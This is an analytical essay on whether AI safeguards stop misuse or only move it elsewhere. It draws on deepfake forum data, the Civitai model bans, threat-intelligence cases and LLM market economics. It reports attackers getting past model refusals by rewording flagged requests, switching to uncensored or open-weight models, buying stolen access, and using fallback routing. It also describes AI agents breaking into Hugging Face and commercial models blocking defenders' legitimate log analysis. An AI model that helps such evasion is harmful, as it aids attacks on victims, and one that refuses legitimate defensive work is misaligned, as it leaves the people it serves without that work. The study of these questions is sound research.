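*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured posts on forums instead of models. It studied two events a week apart, which was too close together to separate their effects. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and required platforms to remove them on request. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company it relied on withdrew its services.

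The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. For each section that contained sexual deepfakes, they built a synthetic control, the kind of weighted comparison used for the age-verification laws, from sections of the same forum devoted to other kinds of pornography. They attributed any deepfake posts above the predicted level to the two events.

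| Forum section | Posts per week, compared with prediction | New contributors per week, compared with prediction | Placebo p-value for posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated images | +103 | +11 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No reliable estimate | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No reliable estimate | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | 0.100 |

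Some of these increases are large. Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the study period, so an increase of 737 is about half the average. The increase on 4chan was about a third of its average. Of 1,000 sampled opening posts from the 4chan board, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes.

The p-values come from a placebo test. The researchers pretended each comparison section had been the one affected, built a synthetic control for it, and measured how much worse the prediction became after 28 April. If the prediction worsens most for the deepfake section out of 27 sections, its p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan only ten sections were suitable, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.10 however strong the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat this lowest possible value as significant, but it is weaker evidence than the results from the other two forums.

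The researchers conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between platforms instead of suppressing it. The data give good reason to doubt that activity on these forums fell, but the evidence that it moved there from elsewhere is less convincing, partly because of the timing. On Website A, deepfake posts began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the start of the "after" period back to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average increase was almost the same, at 763 posts a week. Users may have been anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one, or responding to something else. On Website B, AI-generated posts fell slightly until mid-June before rising sharply. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its "after" period began while the forum was still recovering.

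The comparison sections also may not show what would have happened without the new law and the shutdown. They cover other kinds of pornography on the same forum, so they share its outages and seasonal changes, but they did not benefit in the same way from improvements in AI image and video generation during 2025. A section for AI images could have outgrown them without either event.

MrDeepfakes was also probably too small for its former contributors to account for most of the increase. It had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. If all its contributors had moved to Website A and kept posting at that rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts a week. Website A also gained about 2,500 newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, more than the 1,880 that MrDeepfakes had in its lifetime. These comparisons are rough because MrDeepfakes may have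 been busier in its last year, a post can contain one image or many, and someone who returned after two months away counted as newly active.

Changes in how users label their posts could explain part of the pattern on Website B. Users choose the categories there, and posts labelled as AI-generated rose while those labelled as celebrities appeared to fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some people may have dropped the celebrity label because it had become risky.

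The study can't isolate the effect of Civitai's ban either, since the ban took effect in the fourth week of the "after" period. The number of posts still averaged above the predicted level through September, so the loss of at least 50,000 models did not cause an obvious collapse in posting on these forums. There might have been more posts if Civitai had kept the models.

### The argument that company choices still matter

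Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once an unguarded model is available, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They point out that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the models become harder to find. They also cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find the pirated material.

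The piracy research supports the general point about friction, but it may not give a good estimate for deepfakes. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, but someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no legitimate version to buy and might either give up or search harder.

The most relevant evidence from Kamachee and colleagues compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Stability AI trained the first generation on web images that included a substantial amount of pornography. It filtered adult images out of the training data for the second, released in November 2022, and appears to have stopped filtering them for the third, SDXL. The researchers counted the versions of each generation that users had adapted and shared on Civitai. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

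| Generation | Adult images in training data | Adapted models tagged as sexual or otherwise adult | Ratio to other adapted models | Other adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

The fall from 37,075 adult models to 186 may not be entirely due to filtering. The second generation was unpopular for every purpose, and the number of other adapted models also fell by almost 99%. The ratio of adult models to other adapted models is a better measure of the change in adult use specifically, and it fell by a little more than half. The filter may have contributed to the general unpopularity, since some users said they had abandoned the model because it couldn't make adult images. If so, the fall in the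 ratio understates the filter's effect.

Either way, the comparison measures roughly the filter's own effect rather than the net effect, because people who wanted adult images could keep using the first generation, and later SDXL. The low figure for the second generation is consistent with nearly all of them having done so.

The example suggests that timing matters. Users could ignore the filtered model because its unfiltered predecessor was already on their computers. If Stability AI had filtered the first generation, users would have had no earlier version to return to, and would have had to train the missing ability into the model or wait for another company to release an unfiltered one. Company choices could therefore have a large effect before the first capable unguarded model appears and a much smaller one afterwards. Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that early releases shape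 what users expect and what communities build.

By the time Civitai banned the models, people had already downloaded them millions of times. The ban may still have stopped many casual users. 404 Media expected it to hamper the making of sexual deepfakes "at least temporarily", and the copied files and forum posts do not rule this out.

### When people respond before the ban begins

Difference-in-differences relies on a period before the treatment when behaviour was normal. Italy's ban came with so little warning that the preceding weeks were a reasonable baseline. Civitai's users, however, had a month of signals that the rules were changing, then a final notice that gave uploaders time to save their files.

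Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues found that 62% of that month's new harmful models across the eight sites appeared on the archive, and 79% of those arrived on a single day, 24 April. This looks more like mass copying than the migration they describe, because the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely declined, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Copying would have left the originals in place and made a second supply available before the ban began.

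Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher could observe every download of a model depicting a real person:

| | Civitai | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Month of warning | 250,000 | 30,000 |
| Month after the ban | 0 | 35,000 |

Compared with the normal month, the ban reduced downloads by 100,000 at Civitai and raised them by 30,000 elsewhere, so the displacement rate was 30%. With the month of warning as the baseline, Civitai's loss would be 250,000, the gain elsewhere 5,000, and the rate only 2%. That baseline makes displacement look smaller because the rush to save models exaggerates the fall at Civitai and early copying hides most of the rise at other hosts.

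Even the 30% figure would leave out some continuing misuse. In this example, people saved 150,000 more models than usual during the warning, and they can keep using each one to make images without downloading it again. Part of the apparent fall is just people downloading the files earlier. This is less of a problem when a hosted chatbot provider announces stricter refusals, because users can't save the model, although they can use the notice to find another provider.

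An earlier baseline would avoid the rush, but the number of deepfake models was growing quickly in late 2024, so a researcher who ended the "before" period in March 2025 would have to predict how much further it would have grown by the summer. An unaffected host could help with that prediction. Hugging Face is unsuitable because it received the copies. Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, is unsuitable because it also restricted sexual models and those depicting celebrities under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

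## Cyber misuse: from refusing models to open-weight ones

People who lost access to Civitai's deepfake models could look for identical copies on another host, but a hacker refused by one AI model has to find a different model, usually a weaker one. Security researchers and AI companies have recorded some attackers making this switch. Their evidence comes from case reports, forum posts and counts of banned accounts, which they collected to warn defenders rather than to measure displacement.

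The best evidence that a safeguard displaced misuse would be a record of one person being refused help with a task by one model and then completing it with another. Finding an attacker on a second model is weaker evidence, because many people use several providers during the same period (economists call this multi-homing). A stated preference for open-weight models is weaker still, since someone may prefer them for their privacy or low price.

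### What attackers did after a refusal

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save records of what their users ask. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected these records from attackers' machines. Most of these attackers had persuaded the model to help without sophisticated methods, so they had no reason to switch to another.

One attacker did switch models after a refusal. This Spanish speaker was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a long time trying to change the first model's answer before moving to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The attacker's AI agent went on to copy at least one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The refusal very probably caused the switch, since the switch came after it and the person and the task stayed the same.

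Another attacker, who knew little about programming and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model wrote a basic version before it began to object, then kept resisting as the attacker pressed it to fix the tool. Talos concludes that safeguards accomplished little when they did engage. Still, the attacker spent a lot of effort arguing with this model when others would have complied, so a refusal doesn't automatically make an attacker switch models.

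Talos doesn't say how many attackers its records cover, so we can't calculate a switching rate from the one attacker who switched models. Cisco also sells security products, so it has a reason to stress that AI companies' own protections are not enough.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who had little need to switch models. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files and found that he had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten of his requests, and each time he reworded the request and got what he wanted. The safeguards prevented almost none of his misuse, so there was almost none to move to another model. A low number of users switching models can therefore mean either that refusals stop people for good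 or that they hardly stop anyone.

A propaganda case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the clearest timeline. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

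The user had stayed with ChatGPT and taken only the refused work elsewhere. A researcher who counted departing users would have found no displacement, and only the user's return let OpenAI learn that the campaign had gone ahead. It's not clear what replaced ChatGPT in the planning. The user's reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, but also hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves. If they did, the harm continued without any misuse moving to another model.

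The campaign attracted almost no attention. On one YouTube channel that OpenAI linked to it, no video had more than four views by late November. The refusal may not be the reason, since two other Chinese campaigns that did use ChatGPT also attracted little or no engagement, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

### Attackers who use several models

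OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of the groups OpenAI bans appear to use more than one company's models. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation on its model Claude that OpenAI linked to the same people.

Displacement would produce this order of events, but the group may have been using both models all along. Anthropic's announcement shows when the company discovered the activity, not when the group first used Claude. The two companies could settle the question by comparing records. If the group's activity on Claude began or jumped soon after OpenAI's ban, displacement would be the likely explanation, whereas steady use from before the ban would point to multi-homing.

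Attackers also use one model to prepare work for another. OpenAI found a Russian operation using ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video generators. Banning that operation from ChatGPT might also reduce its use of the video generators, making the bypass effect at those companies negative, at least until the operation found another way to write the prompts.

Attackers don't always prefer models with fewer safeguards. The operators of the two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT reached it from China through VPNs, although they could have run capable Chinese models with fewer safeguards at home. ChatGPT declined some of their requests, including requests for personal attacks on a dissident, but they kept using it for other work. OpenAI writes that it can't determine why they chose an American model. They may have wanted better English or been used to ChatGPT.

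Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Google is highly confident that they used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, because the code has the textbook style and explanatory notes typical of AI output. It doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. But Google can't tell from the code whether the criminals tried Gemini first and were refused, used several models, or never considered Gemini, so it doesn't know whether its safeguards sent them to another model.

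### What attackers say they prefer

The security company ReliaQuest (2026), which monitors criminal forums, reported in June that users there routinely complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. One called OpenAI's models "unusable for a long time now". Many now prefer open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral, even though these are less capable, because they find them more predictable and less likely to interrupt an attack halfway through.

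This is the most explicit evidence that refusals influence which models attackers choose, but it consists of stated preferences. ReliaQuest's announcement doesn't say how many users expressed them or how many had switched. It also gives other reasons to prefer open-weight models, which can run privately and don't depend on a company keeping a session open. Some of these users would choose one even if ChatGPT never refused. The announcement also promotes AI systems that ReliaQuest sells for defending against attacks.

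Talos and ReliaQuest both benefit commercially from concern about AI-assisted attacks, yet they disagree about safeguards. Talos found that most attackers got past them easily, while ReliaQuest found that attackers resent them. They may disagree because they looked in different places. Suppose 100 attackers try a model with safeguards, and 50 get what they want and keep using it, while the other 50 give up on it within a day. Months later, most of the logs from that model's coding tool will come from those who stayed, so a researcher reading them will conclude that refusals rarely matter. A researcher who reads forum complaints instead will find mainly those who left, and will conclude that refusals drive everyone away.

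In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, summarised in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attacks' speed and low cost largely to freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which programs use a hosted model.

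The agency's phrase covers both running an open model and buying resold access to a hosted one. An attacker who runs an open model has either stopped using providers that have safeguards or never used them, while one who buys resold access still has to deal with the hosted model's refusals. The NCSC doesn't say how common each route is, and Martin doesn't cite refusals as a reason for taking either. The agency has no product to sell, but it wants organisations to improve their security, and it learns mostly about attacks that victims notice and report.

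### Banned accounts and stolen access

A ban gives an attacker a stronger reason to go elsewhere than a single refusal does. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only bans where Anthropic knew enough about what the users had done to classify it. The study covers what the attackers did with Claude before the ban, so it can't show whether they then stopped, opened a new account or moved to another model.

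The share of these accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as attackers doing more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Displacement could produce the same rise. If 41 of the 67 low-risk attackers in every 100 accounts had left for other models and nothing else had changed, the 33 higher-risk accounts would make up 56% of the 59 still on Claude. There is no evidence that this happened, but percentages of one provider's banned accounts can't rule it out.

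Some attackers respond to restrictions by regaining access to the same model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal market in access to Claude stolen from paying customers. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who create a series of accounts to use premium models anonymously and avoid usage limits. Like the Italians who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, these attackers still face the same model's refusals. Price and anonymity would attract them to this market even without a ban.

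Even people who buy access may not know which model they are using. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. A survey of those customers would have recorded them as Claude users.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have additional safeguards against it. All the cyber cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have escaped detection. Attackers also had less opportunity to use these two models, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and released Fable to the public only in June 2026. Misuse may also have moved within the company, with attackers choosing whichever Claude model refuses less. A provider could check this in its own records by testing whether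 accounts refused by one of its models then send the same request to another.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have an interest in showing that they catch abuse and that their safeguards work. OpenAI also competes with the developers of the Chinese models its reports mention. Each source leaves out a different group of attackers.

| Source | Whom it observes | Who is missing | What it shows about switching |
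|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | Attackers who left logs behind | Careful attackers, and many who use only local models | One switch that a refusal very probably caused |
| Uren | One careless hacker | Everyone else | Safeguards too weak to prompt a switch |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A user who returned after a refusal | Users who never came back | Refused work continued, by unknown means |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Groups that OpenAI caught | Groups that it didn't catch | Use of several models, with no clear cause |
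| OpenAI, June 2026 | Chinese operators on ChatGPT | Operators who used only Chinese models | A preference for a model with safeguards |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini users and recovered attack code | Which model wrote the code | Misuse of another model, with no known cause |
| ReliaQuest | People who post on criminal forums | Those who don't post | A stated preference, partly because of refusals |
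| Martin, on the NCSC | Attacks that organisations report | Attacks that nobody notices | Use of open models and resold access |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned Claude accounts | The same people after the ban | Nothing about switching |
| Anthropic | Its most notable cases | Typical misuse, by its own account | Attempts to regain access to Claude |

No source in the table compares attackers' behaviour before and after a provider introduced a safeguard. The evidence shows that refusals can lead attackers to switch models, but not how often this happens.

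### Whether a weaker substitute is a gain

A safeguard may still reduce harm when a refused request reappears on another model, if that model is worse at hacking. Counting requests misses this because it treats every such request as a complete failure of the safeguard. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much worse the leading open-weight models are.

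AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that normally need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack alone on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

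Safeguards on the open-weight models barely interfered with the tests, and the models were cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models solved every time.

Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt with a closed model and 30 succeed. The provider adds a safeguard, so all 100 switch to a weaker open-weight model, and only 20 succeed. The displacement rate for requests is 100%, but successful attacks fall by a third. The number of successes would return to 30 if the attackers made 150 attempts instead of 100, which the lower price might allow. But repeated attempts help only with attacks that the weaker model can sometimes complete.

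One argument that refusals accomplish little is that most attacks don't need a leading model. Uren writes that the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now get the same level of automation from an open-weight model on his own computer. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting with AI. If last year's capabilities are enough to break into a poorly protected company, it makes little difference that open-weight models are several months behind. Uren concludes that governments should focus on improving security, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

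The case for refusals starts with the effort some attackers make to use closed models instead of open-weight ones. According to Anthropic, one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways of getting into an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies within four days, but never reached the model. People wouldn't go to this trouble if an open-weight model served them equally well. Attackers who used a closed model when open ones were available presumably expected better results from it, so forcing them to switch should usually leave them worse off. An exception would be an attacker who had never tried an open-weight model and finds, after a refusal, that it works better.

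The effort criminals put into stealing access to the leading models is evidence that these models are worth more to them than the free ones. It is also evidence that criminals expect the models to help them despite the safeguards, since a model that refused every malicious request would be worth little to them.

Unskilled attackers may lose the most from switching to a weaker model, because they rely on it for expertise and can't correct its mistakes as an expert could. Talos found that beginners could use AI to build working malicious tools but couldn't improve or repair them, whereas skilled attackers got far more from the same technology.

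Criminals also have to change tools when police disrupt malware services. Uren describes how Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, gained customers when police shut down its competitors and lost them when police disrupted it in November 2025. Those customers had alternatives, but the security company Proofpoint observed that rebuilding their attacks around new tools took time and effort. The delays were often short, and several other disrupted services returned within six months. Switching AI models is probably easier, because an attacker may be able to keep the same software and connect it to a different model.

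The evidence suggests that refusals do little to prevent routine attacks on poorly protected targets. An alternative model that is months behind is already good enough, and many attackers don't need one because the original model helps them. Refusals are more useful against attacks that only the newest models can carry out, because they delay criminals until an open-weight model catches up. AISI calls this delay "preparation time" for defenders. The four to seven months it measured may not apply to the latest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026, were among the largest advances AISI had seen, and it warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

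### Defenders also switch

Preparation time helps defenders only if they can use the leading models during it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff wanted to use AI to help analyse the attack logs. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that leading commercial models blocked their requests. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people preparing one.

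The staff switched to GLM-5.2. They could run it on systems the company controlled and keep sensitive records there, but SiliconANGLE presents the refusals as the reason for the switch. The episode is therefore one of the best-documented cases of people switching to an open-weight model because of a safeguard, and these people were the victims of the attack. According to Talos, the agents that attacked them had been working in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards.

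SiliconANGLE also states that GLM-5.2 reaches the capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which GLM-5.2 was at best level with the older Opus 4.6. It was evidently still good enough to read through attack records quickly.

A researcher who measured displacement from total traffic would count these defenders as attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new filter blocks 1,000 requests about hacking:

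| Who sent the requests | Blocked by the filter | Reappeared on open-weight models | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Defenders | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |

The displacement rate for misuse is 25%, but estimating it from total traffic gives 65%. Defenders could easily be more persistent than attackers, since a company under attack can't drop the task. If attackers were more persistent, the estimate from total traffic would be too low.

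Sorting the requests by content wouldn't solve the problem. The classifier that blocked Hugging Face's staff would probably label the same records as harmful wherever they appeared. Uren makes a similar point about the hacker with ten flagged requests, whose work looked like a legitimate security test to anyone who didn't know his intentions.

Some providers now check who their users are. Guru and colleagues describe a programme through which Anthropic lets verified security professionals keep using its models for work that could serve either attack or defence. Such a programme should reduce the number of defenders who switch to other models. It could also help researchers exclude known defenders' requests from the count of blocked requests. It wouldn't help them do the same for requests that reappear on open-weight models, because anyone can download those models without proving who they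 are. If the programme brought many defenders back to Claude, use of open-weight models for hacking-related work would fall even if every attacker carried on as before.

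## The market for language models: how readily users switch

Case reports show that some attackers change models after a refusal, but not how often. Economists have much better data on how ordinary customers choose between language models when prices change or a new model comes out. These choices show how much effort switching takes and which models people treat as substitutes. They don't give a displacement rate, because most of these customers are businesses with no harmful requests to make.

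### What a diversion ratio measures

A diversion ratio is the share of users leaving one product who switch to a particular alternative. If 100 people stop using provider A's model and 50 of them switch to provider B's, the diversion ratio from A to B is 50%.

Displacement depends on these ratios because some destinations will refuse the request too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A refuses 100 users who each have one harmful request:

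| Where the refused users go | Users | Share of their requests served there | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider B, which has a similar safeguard | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| An open-weight model without safeguards | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Nowhere, because they give up | 30 | None | 0 |

The displacement rate is 30%. If 20 users had gone to B and 50 to the open-weight model, it would have been 54%, although just as many people gave up. In general:

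displacement rate = sum over other models of (diversion ratio to the model × share of the refused requests it serves)

If half of the 40 users whom B also refuses then move to the open-weight model, the displacement rate in the first example rises from 30% to 50%. A diversion ratio that counts only each user's first switch would leave out these later moves.

The ratio also depends on why people leave. A small price rise drives away the customers least attached to A, while a refusal affects everyone who makes that type of request, including A's most loyal users. The two groups may switch to different alternatives, so a ratio estimated from price changes may not hold for refusals.

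### Using several models at once

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied records from two marketplaces, OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenRouter is an aggregator, which sells access to hundreds of models from many providers through a single interface. Its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and they can switch models by editing a line of code. Azure probably serves more established firms, but it offers fewer models. Both marketplaces measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for.

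About 25% of firms on Azure used more than one model in a given month in mid-2023, and about 50% did by mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still relied on one of them for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work between models.

These figures count models instead of providers. A firm with two OpenAI models counts as using several, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure during the study. The share of firms with access to a second provider could therefore be lower than 50%, or higher if many firms also bought from companies outside Azure. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer mentions firms that use several models. The Azure figures therefore depend on the working paper.

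Surveys suggest that using more than one provider has become common. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 chat users had used at least two companies' assistants in the previous six months, and those who left ChatGPT spread out across its competitors. The sample is small, and the figure may include people who tried a second assistant only once. Firms seem to add providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that the share of large firms using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81% in roughly a year, while only 11% of teams changed provider.

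Misuse can move without anyone changing provider in that sense. The user who wanted ChatGPT's help with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, took only the refused work elsewhere. Someone who already has a second account can do this in a minute. A user who sends 90% of their requests to one model could still send every harmful request to another, if harmful requests make up no more than 10% of the total.

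### Prices and new releases

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues write that open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter still stayed below 30%, but their weekly data show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% in December. The 30% figure may also be out of date. Park (2026), citing a CNBC investigation, reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have handled at least 30% of business tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 2026, with a peak of 46%.

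Still, many customers were paying about ten times as much for a closed model when they could have switched to an open-weight one with the same benchmark scores by changing a line of code. Benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or customers may worry about an open-weight model's reputation, privacy or support. Customers also face switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that these costs slow customers down but don't stop them, and gives the example of Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

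To measure how customers respond to price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day. Comparing different models would mix the effect of price with that of quality, because better models cost more and also attract more use. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host whose price is 10% higher gets about 11% less use. That is a modest response for a nominally identical product, though hosts also differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software accounts for some of the response, because it picks the host unless the customer specifies one.

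When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals such as GPT-4o barely changed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes this pattern and suggests that programmers who wanted the best coding model were mostly using Sonnet already, or that some customers were loyal to the brand. Claude 4 Sonnet later drew its use mainly from 3.7. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, grew quickly without any visible drop in the use of other models.

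These case studies follow use for about 20 days on either side of a release, but rivals matter more over a longer period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which tracked OpenRouter sales until October 2026, estimates that newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the market share a leading model loses in its first year, while the developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how the calculation treats models from the same company.

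A model can lose share without losing customers. Among leading models still on sale after a year, the typical model's share of tokens fell by 91% between its fourth and fifty-second weeks, but its revenue fell by only 8% because spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. Under a different definition of a leading model, revenue fell by 39%. Newer models seem to have gained largely by attracting new spending. Similarly, if a rival's share of harmful requests rises after a provider introduces a safeguard, many of those requests may come from people the provider never refused, because the market is growing so fast.

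### Closed and open-weight models as separate groups

The simplest way to estimate switching is to assume that people who leave a product move to the others in proportion to how much each is used. Suppose closed model A handles 200 billion tokens a week, other closed models handle 600 billion and open-weight models handle 200 billion. Open-weight models would then get 200 out of 800, or 25%, of the use that moves from A to other models.

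A nested demand model drops this assumption. It sorts products into groups and lets people switch more readily within a group than between groups. Coffee drinkers whose favourite brand becomes more expensive mostly buy another coffee, even if tea has a large share of the market. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much the groups matter. At 0 the groups make no difference, and as the parameter approaches 1 hardly anyone switches between them.

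In his New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimated this number at 0.78, with closed and open-weight models as the two groups. He used 27 weeks of data up to February 2026. Prices of individual models almost never changed, so he combined each provider's models into flagship, mid-range and cheap products, whose average prices did vary. When one product's price rises by 1%, use of another product in the same group rises by 0.126% on average, compared with 0.008% for a product in the other group. Substitution is therefore about 15 times stronger within groups than between them (95% confidence interval: 10 to 49).

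In the example above, a 10% price rise at A would then move about 7.6 billion tokens to other closed models and less than 0.2 billion to open-weight ones. Open-weight models would get about 2% of the use that moves between models, instead of 25%. If refused users behaved like this, displacement would depend almost entirely on whether the other closed providers refused the same requests.

The estimate relies on Lisk's assumption that people who aren't on OpenRouter, the "outside option", make up half of the market. The result is similar if their share is a third, but at two-thirds Lisk's model gives impossible values. This is a serious gap for estimating displacement, because a customer who leaves OpenRouter may have given up, gone directly to a provider or started running a model privately, and Lisk can't distinguish between these cases.

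### Automatic fallback

Some requests move to another model automatically. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that a developer can list several models in order of preference, and if the first returns an error, OpenRouter sends the same request to the next. These errors include downtime, rate limits, and blocks by content moderation. A developer may set this up to keep an app running during outages, but it then applies to all the app's users, including those who don't know which model they are using.

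Automatic fallback removes the friction that might otherwise stop a refused user. How much misuse moves then depends on which models the developer has listed. If the next model serves the request, all of the misuse moves, but if every model on the list declines, the user is no better off than without fallback. OpenRouter describes fallback only for errors, however, so it doesn't cover refusals written as ordinary answers, which models that have learned to refuse often give.

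Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar feature within one company. Safety classifiers on its newer Claude models can decline a request, and developers can choose to have declined requests sent automatically to another Claude model. Anthropic sets the default route according to the type of request and the model's capability. Some types of declined request go to a less capable model, while others stay refused. Harmless work on cybersecurity or biology can also trigger the classifiers, so the people who benefit from the fallback may include many with no bad intentions.

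This kind of fallback makes a provider's logs harder to interpret. After a conversation falls back to a second model, later requests in it can go straight to that model for about an hour. The first model may then refuse once where it would otherwise have refused ten times, and a researcher counting refusals could mistake the drop for users giving up.

An aggregator is better placed to measure displacement, because it handles the request before and after the switch. OpenRouter tells the developer which model answered, so it could in principle use its records to count how often one provider's model served a request that another had blocked. It doesn't appear to have published such figures. They would cover only developers who had set up a fallback list and so had already decided that a blocked request should go to another model.

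### From ordinary customers to refused users

A refusal gives a user a much stronger reason to take a task elsewhere than a 10% price rise does, because a customer can still use the product for that task at the higher price. But the refused user has no reason to close their account, since the product works as well as before for everything else. The divide between closed and open-weight models is also likely to matter less to them. Businesses may stay with closed models for their quality or support, but neither helps with a request that all the closed providers refuse. This is consistent with attackers on criminal forums saying they prefer open-weight models despite their weaker abilities.

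There are also reasons to expect refused users to switch less than ordinary customers. A company whose product depends on a language model has engineers who can move the product to another model, and it stands to lose money if they don't. Someone who asks for an abusive message on impulse may not bother to open a second account. The market data therefore don't establish whether refused users switch more or less than ordinary customers.

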